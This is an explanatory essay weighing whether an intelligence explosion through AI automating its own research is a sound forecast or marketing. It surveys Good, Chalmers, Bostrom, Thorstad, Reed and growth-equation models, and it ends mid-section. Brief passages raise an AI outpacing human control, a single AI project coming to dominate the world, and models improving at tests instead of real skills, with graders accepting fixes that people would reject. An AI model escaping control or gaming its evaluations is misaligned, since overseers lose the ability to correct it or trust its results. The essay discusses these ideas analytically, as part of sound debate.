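# Is the Intelligence Explosion a Coherent Forecast or a Promotional Story?

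## What the intelligence-explosion claim says and what its critics charge

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence (AI) speeds up its own progress so sharply that advances that would otherwise take years arrive within months or less. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* by Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) defines it in roughly this way. The paper's twenty-two authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. The proposed cause is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then build still better ones.

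The idea goes back to the 1960s, and for decades it circulated mostly among mathematicians, futurists and science-fiction writers. By 2026 it had become part of what AI companies tell the public. That June, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said that AI that designs and trains its own successors was plausible but uncertain, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, predicted it by March 2028. According to The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* (2026), both companies had just announced preliminary filings for a stock-market listing.

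Critics often make two objections together, one about the machines and one about the people who discuss them. The computer scientist Cal Newport (2026), in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, argues that nobody knows how to build a superintelligent machine, and he also calls recursive self-improvement "a rhetorical crutch" for people who want to discuss science fiction somberly. The second objection could be true even if such machines were coming.

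### Good's loop and Kurzweil's curve

The mathematician Irving John Good gave the argument its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can. An intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people ever need to make, he wrote, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

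Much of this argument's force comes from the definition. A machine that beats people at everything necessarily beats them at designing machines. But the definition doesn't establish how much better each new machine will be than the one before, how long it will take to build, or whether the design problem gets harder faster than the designers improve. Good assumes the answers when he writes "unquestionably," and the philosopher David Thorstad disputes that step. Good also started with a machine already superior to every person at every mental task. In the present-day version, AI starts out good at one job, AI research, and is supposed to progress from there.

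Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, adopted Good's argument in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) and called its outcome a singularity, a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil used the word for a future period of technological change so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. He wrote that growth rates would become so extreme that they would look to ordinary humans like a rupture in history, but would stay finite, unlike in a mathematical singularity, where growth reaches infinity at a finite date.

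Kurzweil reached his forecast by extending a trend rather than by reasoning from a mechanism, as Good did. He plotted milestones from the origin of life to the World Wide Web, found that the gaps between them kept shrinking, and estimated that the rate of fundamental technical change doubles every decade. For the date he relied mostly on computer hardware. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs the calculation as follows. All living human brains together perform about 10²⁶ computations per second. By the mid-2040s a thousand dollars will buy that much computing power, and the world will spend about a trillion dollars a year on computers. Each year's new machines will then be a billion times as powerful as all human brains combined, which puts the singularity around 2045. AI Impacts could find no reason why the threshold should be a billion, since by the same arithmetic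 machines match humanity's computing power in the early 2030s. Kurzweil also did not compare the speed of software progress with that of hardware, so the software might not be ready when the hardware is.

Kurzweil also describes a loop of machines improving their own design, but he uses it to explain how the curve keeps rising once change has become too fast for unaided humans to follow. Different evidence would therefore count against each argument. A long stall in chip manufacturing would wreck Kurzweil's timetable but do much less harm to Good's loop, which can also run on better designs for the same chips. A finding that every improvement in AI makes the next one much harder to discover would directly undermine Good's loop.

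### How people build a model

The companies describe "AI improving AI" as AI systems taking over jobs in a research department. This is more ordinary than the program rewriting itself overnight that the phrase may bring to mind.

A modern AI model is a very large collection of numbers, which a training program adjusts step by step until the model predicts its training text well. Developing a new model starts with ideas, such as a new way of selecting the text or a change in the model's internal layout. Engineers turn the ideas into code, and researchers test them on small models first because a mistake at full size is expensive. The company then begins the training run for the model it means to release, which can take three months or more. A further round of training follows. In one common method, the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training reinforces whatever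 led to correct answers. The writer Eryk Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, credits this method with much of the recent improvement in coding and mathematics.

Most of the computing power in AI development goes into the search for a training recipe. The research organization Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, with only about a tenth going to the final training runs of released models and the rest to experiments, artificial training data and basic research. The search is also unreliable. *The Smol Training Playbook*, an account by the open-model company Hugging Face of how it built a language model, describes small experiments whose promising results did not carry over to larger scale, and a training run that the team restarted after a trillion tokens (fragments of text). Automating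 AI research would therefore have to include running experiments that fail and deciding when to abandon them.

AI systems now contribute to several parts of the process, some more than others. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's codebase as of May. Claude can also run an experiment well once somebody has specified it. By the company's account, it still lags in choosing which problems to work on, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach.

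In the proposed loop, AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, which produces better AI systems, which enlarge it again. Chan and colleagues calculate that after full automation, even today's pace of efficiency gains would multiply the automated workforce a hundredfold within months or years. The population of American researchers took seven decades to grow that much. They focus on a software-driven intelligence explosion, which comes only from better algorithms, data and code while the stock of chips stays roughly fixed. A company can use an improved model for research almost immediately, whereas a better chip has to be manufactured first.

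Salvaggio reasonably asks what the "self" in self-improvement is. One model helps produce another inside a company that supplies chips, data, goals and a good deal of human judgment, and it is this whole arrangement that improves. He points out that every automated step needs a signal to replace a person's judgment of whether the result is good. Such signals are plentiful for code, which either runs or fails to run, but scarce for choosing a research question.

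### Five claims of rising strength

People who argue about the intelligence explosion are frequently arguing about different things. At least five claims go under the name, each stronger than the one before:

1. AI speeds up AI research.
2. The speed-up sustains itself: progress keeps getting faster without growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or training compute.
3. The acceleration is steep enough to compress years of advances into months or less. This is the intelligence explosion proper.
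4. Broad superintelligence follows, meaning systems far more capable than the best humans at virtually every mental task.
5. Human history breaks, as in Vinge's singularity.

A tool can make researchers faster without setting off a self-sustaining loop. Better computer chips have long powered the software that engineers use to design chips, and no explosion resulted. Under Amdahl's law, a principle from computing, the slowest part of a process caps the gain from speeding up the rest. Suppose AI did four fifths of all research work instantly and people did the remaining fifth at their old pace. Research would go five times as fast and then stay at that speed. Anthropic has run into a mild case of this, since human review of code became a bottleneck once Claude was writing so much of it. Its engineers now merge eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though the company says this almost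 certainly overstates the true productivity gain. The code figures therefore support the claim that AI speeds up AI research, by an uncertain amount, but they provide almost no evidence that the acceleration can sustain itself. That depends on whether the loop can overcome four frictions that Chan and colleagues list: ideas get harder to find, experiments need compute and data, some tasks resist automation, and some processes, such as long training runs, simply take time.

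Progress could also keep accelerating, but slowly. At Kurzweil's rate, with the pace of change doubling every ten years, a year's worth of progress would fit into a month after about thirty-six years. Chan and colleagues get a tenfold faster pace within about a year and a half of full automation, but only if research keeps yielding returns at the level of some historical estimates and nothing else slows progress. Everyone in this part of the dispute may accept that there is a feedback loop, but they disagree about how quickly it speeds up progress, which determines whether governments have decades or months to react.

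Whether very fast AI research leads to broad superintelligence depends on what the research makes AI better at. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that systems may become superhuman in mathematics or computer security long before they are superhuman in general, because work in those fields can be checked quickly and easily. In biology, feedback comes from the laboratory and is slower and noisier. In November 2026, a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, then perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof is very strong evidence of what AI can do in mathematics, but only weak evidence about whether AI research will accelerate itself, and weaker still about whether the same systems could run a clinical trial.

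Superintelligence might also arrive without radically changing the world at first, because experiments take time, specialized materials need supply chains, and regulators must follow procedures. Anthropic, which has no commercial reason to understate the effects, writes that recursive improvement alone would not immediately change industrial production or how societies are organized. It gives the example that more intelligence cannot reveal what a drug does over decades of use.

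The philosopher Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, sorts the same material into broader categories. He divides what he calls the "superintelligence perspective" into imminent recursive self-improvement, imminent superintelligence and imminent transformation. The first combines the claims that AI speeds up research, that the speed-up reinforces itself and that it is dramatic. He describes the transformation as something like a century of technological progress within a decade, which is slightly short of Vinge's "new reality".

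Within each part, Williams distinguishes the direction in which AI is heading from the speed and scale of the change, and this distinction is more useful than the division itself. He is a skeptic, but he thinks the best skeptical arguments do not undermine the predicted direction. They show at most that self-improvement will be slower, superintelligence patchier and transformation more gradual than enthusiasts expect. The distinction also counts against the enthusiasts, because a trend in the predicted direction, such as the steadily growing length of the software tasks that AI can complete, does not establish the predicted speed.

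### The charge of promotion

The second complaint comes from several camps that agree on little else. Gary Marcus, an academic and prominent critic of AI hype, told the news agency AFP that the companies' talk of a slowdown "comes off to me as pre-IPO marketing" (an IPO is a company's first sale of shares to the public). David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's top AI adviser, accuses Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to bring on regulation that would sideline its competitors. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging app Signal, objects that distant dangers draw attention away from present ones such as surveillance and job losses. *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) describes a story in which godlike AI is inevitable and only the people building it can keep humanity safe from it. Some critics go further and fault alarmed outsiders for criti-hype, meaning warnings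 that accept the seller's account of how powerful the product is.

These accusations are about promotional framing, which means presenting a claim so that it attracts money, talent, attention or favorable policy. The timing of Anthropic's June warning gives them some weight. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* notes that the warning appeared days after the company had filed confidentially for its share sale. In the same article, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubts that the call for a slowdown is genuine. He also argues separately that the growing share of AI-written code makes the technology helpful but falls short of "a great leap". Only this second argument bears on the forecast, and whether it is right doesn't depend on Anthropic's financial interests.

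People can promote a claim they sincerely believe. The business professor Ethan Mollick, quoted in *RSI Is the New AGI*, saw "some marketing, and a lot of very sincere beliefs" in Anthropic's account. A founder who expects an intelligence explosion has a good reason to start a company that would profit from one, and will then have a financial reason to keep predicting it. That financial interest is a good reason to check the claim more carefully, but it doesn't show whether the claim is true.

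So whether a claim is sound and whether it serves the person making it are independent questions, and all four combinations occur. The examples below are smaller claims from the same literature, because the explosion has not happened and nobody can yet say whether that forecast is right.

A claim can be self-serving and unsupported. Kurzweil (2001) opens *The Law of Accelerating Returns* by promising readers $40 trillion for reading and understanding it, and concedes in the next lines that authors will do almost anything to hold attention.

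A forecaster with nothing to sell can still be wrong. Good, a scholar with no AI product to market, thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. No one had built one by the time the century ended.

Another disinterested forecast came from Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the writing of the scenario "AI 2027". In 2021, with no AI company to promote, he described how AI might develop up to 2026. Williams judges that the forecast has held up surprisingly well, though it covered the growth of AI's abilities and did not extend to an intelligence explosion.

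A claim can also serve its maker and have real support, which is awkward for both sides. Anthropic says that AI is speeding up its research. In a November 2026 report that Anthropic commissioned, METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, estimated that the company's models were improving on benchmarks at nearly twice their earlier rate and that most of the acceleration was probably due to AI. Two weeks later, Anthropic's shares began trading. According to Salvaggio, the company had redacted the evidence METR found most useful, saying competitors might learn from it, so investors had METR's estimate without that evidence.

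## Philosophical arguments for and against an explosion

Good's argument is missing a premise. Even if a machine better than people at designing machines will design a still better one, the improvement may shrink at every step. If the first machine is 20 percent more capable than its makers, the second 10 percent more capable than the first, and each later gain half the size of the one before, every machine builds something better than itself, yet capability levels off at about 1.46 times the starting point. If every gain is 20 percent instead, the twenty-sixth machine is more than a hundred times as capable as the original makers, and capability keeps growing without limit. Good's reasoning fits both sequences, so an explosion does not "unquestionably" follow from it without an assumption about returns, meaning how much further improvement each improvement makes possible.

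### Chalmers's premises

The philosopher David Chalmers supplied that assumption and gave it a name. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, distinguishes three levels of machine. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument runs:

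1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. Therefore, there will be AI++ before too long.

Every line includes the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything, such as a war, a resource shortage or a decision not to go ahead, that keeps intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems.

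Chalmers gives two reasons for the first premise. First, the brain is a machine, so people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behavior. Second, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have some, should manage it faster. *The Singularity: A Reply* (Chalmers, 2012) later gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role, partly because intelligence may have evolved through extraordinary luck, in which case only planets that had that luck would have anyone to make the argument.

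The second premise depends on how people first build AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. He says biological reproduction is not extendible, because doing it better does not produce more intelligent babies. Brain simulation may not be extendible either, because a better simulation only copies the brain more accurately. Machine learning, the method behind today's models, seems extendible because developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer.

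The third premise introduces Good's loop, and Chalmers adds an assumption that Good left out. This proportionality thesis holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If it is true, each machine can design a successor that improves on it by at least as much as it improved on its own maker, and repeating this leads to superintelligence. The thesis need not hold forever, because a hundred steps would be enough if they were large enough. Chalmers admits that diminishing returns are perhaps the most serious structural obstacle, and gives the example of gains falling from 10 percent to 5 and then 2.5. By the same arithmetic as before, that sequence levels off at about 1.21 times the starting point.

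His evidence against such a decline is thin. He expects a 10 percent gain in the relevant abilities to lead to breakthroughs worth more than 10 percent. His example is Alan Turing, whose modest advantage over an average person in design ability was the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important.

The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected in *Response to 'The Singularity' by David Chalmers* (2012) that a series of exponentially shrinking gains reaches a limit. Chalmers replied that his definitions exclude such a series, because a machine counts as the next in line only if it beats its predecessor by some fixed minimum. This answers the formal point but leaves open whether such a machine can always be built, and Chalmers accepts that a critic may still doubt this. He said he was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries on his article had concentrated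 on the proportionality thesis, since he thought the prospects for a full singularity might depend on it.

A schoolteacher who heard Chalmers speak at Berkeley offered a parody that shows the same gap. The teacher defined a superteacher as someone who surpasses every existing teacher at all teaching activities. Training teachers is a teaching activity, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Chalmers suggests that this argument fails because a teacher who is 10 percent better may not produce pupils who teach 10 percent better, and because the capacity of the human brain sets a limit. AI design may well differ from teaching in both respects, but since the two arguments have the same form, showing that it does requires facts about AI design.

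Chalmers's timetable is also looser than the word "explosion" suggests. He stipulates that "before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so his argument could be sound even if AI never compressed years of progress into months. He treats faster progress separately, as a "speed explosion". Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of design work, and the designers run on the computers, so each doubling also doubles their speed. The first doubling takes two years, the second one year, the third six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. As Chalmers says, physics rules out infinitely many doublings, though perhaps not a very long run of them.

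Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* explains that capability can grow toward infinity at a finite date only if the generation time, the time for one trip around the feedback loop, rapidly approaches zero. A three-month training run keeps the generation time at three months or more unless developers shorten the run or find improvements that don't need a new one. Growth could still outpace any exponential without ever becoming infinite, a neglected class of growth that Ord also describes.

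### Bostrom's equation

Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, put the question about returns into an equation in *Superintelligence* (2014):

**rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance**

Optimization power is the design effort going into the system, weighted by quality. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort it takes to raise the system's intelligence by one more unit. People supply nearly all the effort at first. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group summary of Bostrom's chapter, the feedback loop starts at a "crossover" point, when much of the effort comes from the AI itself. Bostrom expects recalcitrance to fall around the same time. He concludes that the rise to superintelligence will probably take minutes to days (a fast takeoff) or months to years (a moderate one), but he does not rule out a slow one.

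The equation leaves everything to the behavior of recalcitrance. Suppose the machine provides all the effort, in proportion to its intelligence, *I*, with *k* a constant. Then the same equation gives very different futures:

| Recalcitrance as intelligence rises | Rate of improvement | Resulting growth |
|---|---|---|
| Falls in proportion to 1/*I* | *k* × *I*² | Hyperbolic: infinite at a finite date |
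| Stays constant | *k* × *I* | Exponential: equal time for each doubling |
| Rises in proportion to *I* | *k* | Linear |
| Rises in proportion to *I*² | *k* ÷ *I* | Slower and slower, but without a ceiling |

Bostrom's model of an explosion uses the top row. None of the rows has a ceiling like the one in the 1.46 example. A ceiling would require recalcitrance to grow without limit as the machine approached some particular level of intelligence. Knowing only that improvement gets harder is therefore not enough to tell whether progress will stop, become very slow or keep accelerating at a lower rate.

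Some of Bostrom's reasons for expecting low recalcitrance concern gains that a developer can make only once. For instance, a human-level machine that reads very fast could learn a great deal from the internet. One participant in the *Superintelligence 6* discussion asked why such a machine would not already have read most of the internet on its way to human level. This is roughly what happened, since developers now train models on vast amounts of online text well before the models can do a researcher's job. The first automated researcher will therefore not have this easy improvement left to make. Another participant agreed that a promising project would attract more effort, but saw no argument that one project would come to supply more useful inputs than the rest of the world.

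### Thorstad's case for doubt

David Thorstad's criticism is the most developed in the philosophical literature. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he grants that general intelligence is a meaningful idea and that machines may come close to the human level, but he attacks the assumptions about growth. He defines a singularity hypothesis as the claim that the growth of a particular quantity will accelerate and lead to a discontinuity in human history. The quantity he has in mind is the general intelligence of self-improving artificial agents.

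The definition is hard to meet. Exponential growth has a constant percentage rate, so by the usual measure of growth rates it does not accelerate. It can also be slow. At 2 percent a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold, and if it doubled every two years, it would take 20. In Bostrom's hyperbolic model, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level within 17.9 months, and approaches infinity at 18 months.

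The growth must also last until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Thorstad uses an example from demography to warn against extrapolating such growth. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a hyperbolic curve to world population. It matched the past data well but reached infinity in 2026, when the actual population was a little over eight billion.

Thorstad then gives five grounds for doubt. One is that the claim starts with a low probability, so it needs strong evidence, and showing that nothing rules it out is not enough. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* similarly argues that no recursive process in the planet's history has spiraled completely out of control, since each has met some limit. This is a fair reason for a low starting probability, but it gives little indication of where the limit lies. Human industry, for example, transformed much of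 the planet's surface even though it too had limits.

Thorstad next argues that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back. The slow fish near the surface are caught first, and each later catch takes longer. Economists have measured this effect in several fields, including computer chips. Thorstad doesn't think tireless artificial researchers would escape the trend. He concedes that they would cope better with large bodies of knowledge, but insists that the growing difficulty comes from the problem itself, whoever is working on it.

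The third objection is that bottlenecks would limit the overall speed of improvement, as in Amdahl's law. Better hardware requires mines, factories and power plants, and Thorstad finds it implausible that all of these could become thousands of times more efficient overnight. This objection is stronger against an explosion that relies on new chips than against one driven by software, although experiments and training runs are bottlenecks for software too.

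Fourth, physical constraints block some paths to growth. Engineers have shrunk transistors to about ten times the diameter of an atom, packing more of them together generates dangerous heat, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. Chalmers agrees that physics sets limits but thinks it would be surprising if evolution had brought human brains close to them. Both claims can be true, because a limit far above human intelligence would rule out infinite growth but still permit superintelligence.

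Thorstad's fifth and most distinctive ground is that intelligence grows much more slowly than the quantities that have been growing exponentially, such as processing speed. He cites Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing power had produced only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, protein folding, weather prediction and the modeling of oil reservoirs. The highest transistor count on a single chip rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had kept pace, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent, and Thorstad asks anyone who believes that they did to explain what "intelligent" would then mean.

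Whether growth is linear depends on the measure, however. On the Elo scale used for chess ratings, a 400-point lead corresponds to odds of about ten to one, and an 800-point lead to about a hundred to one. Linear growth in Elo is therefore exponential growth in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Chalmers had noticed that for almost any measure of intelligence on which his argument succeeds, there is a rescaled one, perhaps logarithmic, on which it fails. Thorstad invites his opponents to propose a better measure. The relevant one would track how much a system contributes to building its successor, which neither chess ratings nor transistor counts do.

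All five grounds concern how likely the singularity is, and Thorstad says they do not make it physically impossible. They put the burden of proof on its advocates, and he argues that Chalmers and Bostrom have not met it.

He makes two objections to Chalmers's Turing example. First, it samples a single, very favorable moment, the birth of computing, before anyone had made the easy discoveries. Both sides agree that returns were high then, but they dispute whether returns stay high through many rounds of self-improvement. Second, the example shifts from intelligence to design ability. Some of Turing's contemporaries were presumably more intelligent than he was but could not have designed a computer. Replacing "intelligence" with "design ability" throughout does not fix the example, because it is not obvious that Turing's machines could design anything, or that his lead over the average person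 in design ability was small.

Thorstad disputes Bostrom's reasons for expecting low recalcitrance, meaning that intelligence would be easy to improve. He accepts that simulated brains, more training data and better hardware could bring real improvements, but argues that nothing shows these would be large and lasting enough for an explosion. Bostrom also suggests that one clever programming insight might suffice, or that general reasoning might suddenly take over the work of improvement. Thorstad objects that this only restates the hope for rapid improvement and adds no evidence.

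Bostrom's remaining argument is historical. He supposes that capacity has doubled every eighteen months under roughly constant effort, which would mean that recalcitrance has fallen as capacity rose, as in the top row of the table. Thorstad replies that effort was far from constant, because the research needed for each doubling of chip capacity rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. He also objects that chip capacity is not the same thing as intelligence.

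The eighteenfold rise in research effort per doubling is weaker evidence against Bostrom's argument than it appears. At one doubling every two years, transistor counts grew more than two-millionfold over the same period. Effort per additional transistor, which corresponds to recalcitrance in Bostrom's equation, therefore fell by a factor of more than a hundred thousand. If research effort had grown in proportion to transistor counts, the equation would still have produced faster-than-exponential growth. Thorstad's answer to Bostrom therefore depends on his second point, that more transistors do not mean proportionally more intelligence.

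### Why harder ideas need not prevent an explosion

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, then researchers at Epoch AI, reached a similar result for whole economies in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023). Standard models of economic growth assume that ideas get harder to find. These models still predict faster-than-exponential growth if AI can replace people in most tasks and the economy can turn its extra output into more AI workers, because the workforce then grows faster than ideas get harder to find.

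Suppose each doubling of AI capability takes one and a half times as much research as the one before, and each doubling also doubles the effective number of AI researchers. If the first doubling takes a year, the second takes nine months and the third less than seven, and infinitely many would fit into four years. If the research needed triples each time instead, every doubling takes one and a half times as long as the last, and progress slows down. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress speeds up only if the workforce grows faster than the difficulty. Researchers summarize this comparison in a single number, the returns to research effort (r).

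This reply defeats any argument that rules out an explosion simply because ideas are getting harder to find. Thorstad's case is broader, and he notes that several models of explosive growth already include falling research productivity. Erdil and Besiroglu's result also concerns economic output. An economy could grow explosively by adding AI workers of similar ability, without any of them becoming as superior to people as people are to mice.

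*What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* judges the most extreme takeoff scenarios highly improbable, but finds it credible that recursive self-improvement could quickly change the capabilities of models like today's in ways that matter for safety. Most of Thorstad's arguments do not refute this weaker claim. A few rapid rounds of improvement do not require growth across many orders of magnitude, and even the converging series at the start of this section gains 39 percent in three steps.

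Thorstad criticizes such positions in an Into AI Safety interview, *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, where he discusses why people keep retreating to weaker versions of the hypothesis when challenged. Adopting a weaker claim in response to criticism is good practice, but it is a mistake to defend the weak claim while still drawing conclusions from the strong one. For example, Bostrom's argument that a single AI project could come to dominate the world relies on a takeoff too fast for rivals to respond. Thorstad points out that those who expect a slower takeoff need a new argument for that conclusion.

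### Whether "intelligence" and "self" mean anything definite

The claim would be incoherent, not just improbable, if nobody could say what would count as its coming true. Some critics think it has this defect. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, writing for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, complained that Chalmers had consistently refused in a talk to define AI, AI+ and AI++. Chalmers's article does define them, but only by comparing amounts of intelligence, so critics can still ask what is being measured. A participant in the *Superintelligence 6* discussion asked whether a computer that calculates twice as many square roots as another in the same time is twice as smart, or smarter by a fixed amount because it can predict the weather a fixed number of days further ahead.

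Chalmers answers by restating the argument without the word "intelligence". The new version requires an ability, G, where a system with more G can create systems with proportionately more G still. It also requires a link between G and some ability, H, that people care about. G might be programming ability and H a particular kind of reasoning. If people can build a system that exceeds them in G, then unless something prevents it, G will explode and H will rise with it.

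This restatement meets the charge of incoherence. Programming ability can be measured, at least roughly, and anyone can describe what it would look like for programs to write programs that are ever better at programming. But the restated argument supports a weaker conclusion. Good's ultraintelligent machine surpassed people at everything by definition, whereas here an explosion in programming ability brings an explosion in H, such as scientific or political ability, only if the two abilities are connected. Chalmers calls the extent of such connections "a substantive open question".

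The AI researcher François Chollet makes a related objection in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017). He argues that intelligence is always an ability to handle particular kinds of problems in a particular environment. A human brain does little without a body, a language and a culture, and most of what a scientist can do comes from books, instruments and colleagues. If only the brain improved, the rest of the system would limit what the scientist could do. Although Chollet is a leading critic of the explosion, he thinks intelligence can be defined. He later defined it as efficiency in acquiring skills over a range of tasks, taking account of prior knowledge and experience, and Thorstad mentions this definition as one way to make intelligence measurable.

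Chalmers answered earlier critics who argued that intelligence depends on a body and a culture. He says engineers can provide both by giving an AI a robot body and the company of other intelligent systems, or by simulating its surroundings along with its brain, though he accepts that this may take more resources. His answer shows that dependence on the environment does not make superintelligence impossible. It also weakens the case for a fast explosion, because faster software does not speed up clinical trials or elections.

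The word "self" in "self-improvement" is misleading, but this is a smaller difficulty because correcting it does not make the claim incoherent. As Salvaggio observed, no single machine works on itself, but Chalmers's argument does not require one that does. It describes a series of distinct systems, each of which creates the next, and it would work as well if every machine shut down after finishing its successor. *Recursive self improvement is three different things* describes one form of progress as improvement "of systems, not of minds", in which developers put the same model inside better supporting software and it can suddenly do things it could not do before.

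Salvaggio makes a stronger point about closed loops. When a microphone picks up the speaker it feeds, the sound collapses into a howl instead of improving with each pass. AI agents today usually run as many copies of the same trained model, and he argues that they will converge on the same ideas unless something outside the loop supplies variety. Experiments can test this prediction, and a method that preserved variety would answer his objection.

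### Superhuman at research, untrained in everything else

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Tom Reed (2026) accepts for the sake of argument much of what other skeptics deny, including that companies will automate AI research, but argues that broad superintelligence would still not follow quickly. He bases this on Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Reed argues that an AI confined to a data center and improving itself against tests would get better at those tests, but not necessarily become broadly superintelligent.

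Reed argues that nobody becomes good at most things without practice, and that AI companies lack the data their models would need to practice most things. Coding is the exception because the internet contains finished code, while for most other jobs it contains only commentary. A model trained on advice about the board game Dominion learns to write plausible advice rather than to win, and a chess program would likewise learn little from commentary without the games. Reed asks how far AI coding would have come if the internet had never existed, and suggests that most occupations are in that position today.

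The usual answer is that learning algorithms must have room to improve, because people learn from far fewer examples than AI models do. Reed replies that no gain in efficiency helps when the relevant data do not exist. He does not think simulation can supply the missing data either, because researchers in a data center could not tell whether their simulated practice was working. He notes that human maintainers would reject almost half of the AI-written software fixes that automatic graders accept on SWE-Bench, a well-known coding benchmark. Some information also comes into being only when people act. For example, what customers will pay for a new product does not exist as information until someone offers them the product.

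In Chalmers's terms, Reed accepts the explosion in G but denies that H will keep up. Chalmers foresaw this problem and argued that G need not bring H directly if it brings the ability to create systems that have H. Reed's argument applies to that ability too, since even a brilliant designer of learning systems has to give them something to learn from. Reed's opponents say the designer could learn anything quickly once released if it had first invented an ideal method of learning on the job. Reed doubts that anyone could recognize the ideal method without trying it on a varied set of real problems.

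Reed acknowledges that parts of this argument are guesswork. He relies on the observation that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success at set tasks, has so far improved skills piecemeal, and a method that generalized better would weaken his case. His sealed data center is also an extreme case. Companies already sell their models to customers in many industries and can learn from what happens there, so some of the practice he considers indispensable is already happening. Reed expects superintelligence to come eventually, but at a pace set by deployment and data collection. His objection concerns how soon the results of faster AI research would reach medicine, warfare or the running of a large company, and doesn't challenge the acceleration itself.

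## Mathematical models of AI that improves AI

Economists have a standard equation for how research progress depends on the size of the research workforce and on how much harder new ideas become to find. Charles Jones published it in 1995 to describe human research, where a growing number of researchers had produced only fairly steady growth. Writers on AI use the same equation with AI systems doing the research.

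### The growth equation

Chan and colleagues write it as

**dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ**

*A* is software quality, a single number for how good a developer's algorithms, data and code are, and *dA/dt* is how fast it improves. *E* is effective research labor, the number of researchers adjusted for how fast and how well they work. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much a larger team helps. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. At λ = 0.5, they make progress only 1.4 times as fast, because people working at the same time duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. At β = 1, a team of fixed size adds the same absolute amount to *A* every year, so the percentage growth rate halves each time *A* doubles.

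If β is above zero, the percentage growth rate of software quality keeps falling when the research team stays the same size. Human research has kept its pace by hiring. For growth to stay steady, λ times the growth rate of the workforce must equal β times the growth rate of software quality, so λ/β is the number of times quality doubles for each doubling of research labor. Researchers can in principle estimate this ratio, called *r* or the returns to research effort, from historical data. Forethought's 2025 report *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* concluded from such data that AI software was probably improving faster than research effort was growing, which would put *r* above 1.

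Once AI does all the research, *E* depends on *A*, and the loop closes. Better software may let the same chips run more copies of an automated researcher, so that doubling efficiency doubles the workforce. Or it may let the same chips train a more capable researcher. For that case Chan and colleagues assume that doubling *A* is again worth a doubling of researchers, though they call the assumption potentially questionable. Either way *E* is proportional to *A*, and the equation becomes

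**dA/dt = c × A^(1+λ−β)**

where *c* is a constant. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the percentage growth rate, *c* × *A*^(λ−β). It rises as software improves if λ is larger than β, which is the same as saying that *r* is above 1. (Ord uses the letter *r* for the whole exponent, 1+λ−β, which is a different number.)

The table shows what this means when λ is 0.6 and the first doubling of software quality takes a year. The values are only illustrations.

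| *r* | β | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time until software is 1,000 times better | What happens later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.52 times as long | About 122 years | Growth continues, ever more slowly |
| 1 | 0.6 | The same | 10 years | Exponential growth continues |
| 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.87 times as long | 5.8 years | Infinite after 7.7 years |

A value of *r* above 1 is not enough for an intelligence explosion. In the bottom row, the acceleration sustains itself from the first day, but progress still takes almost six years to become four times as fast.

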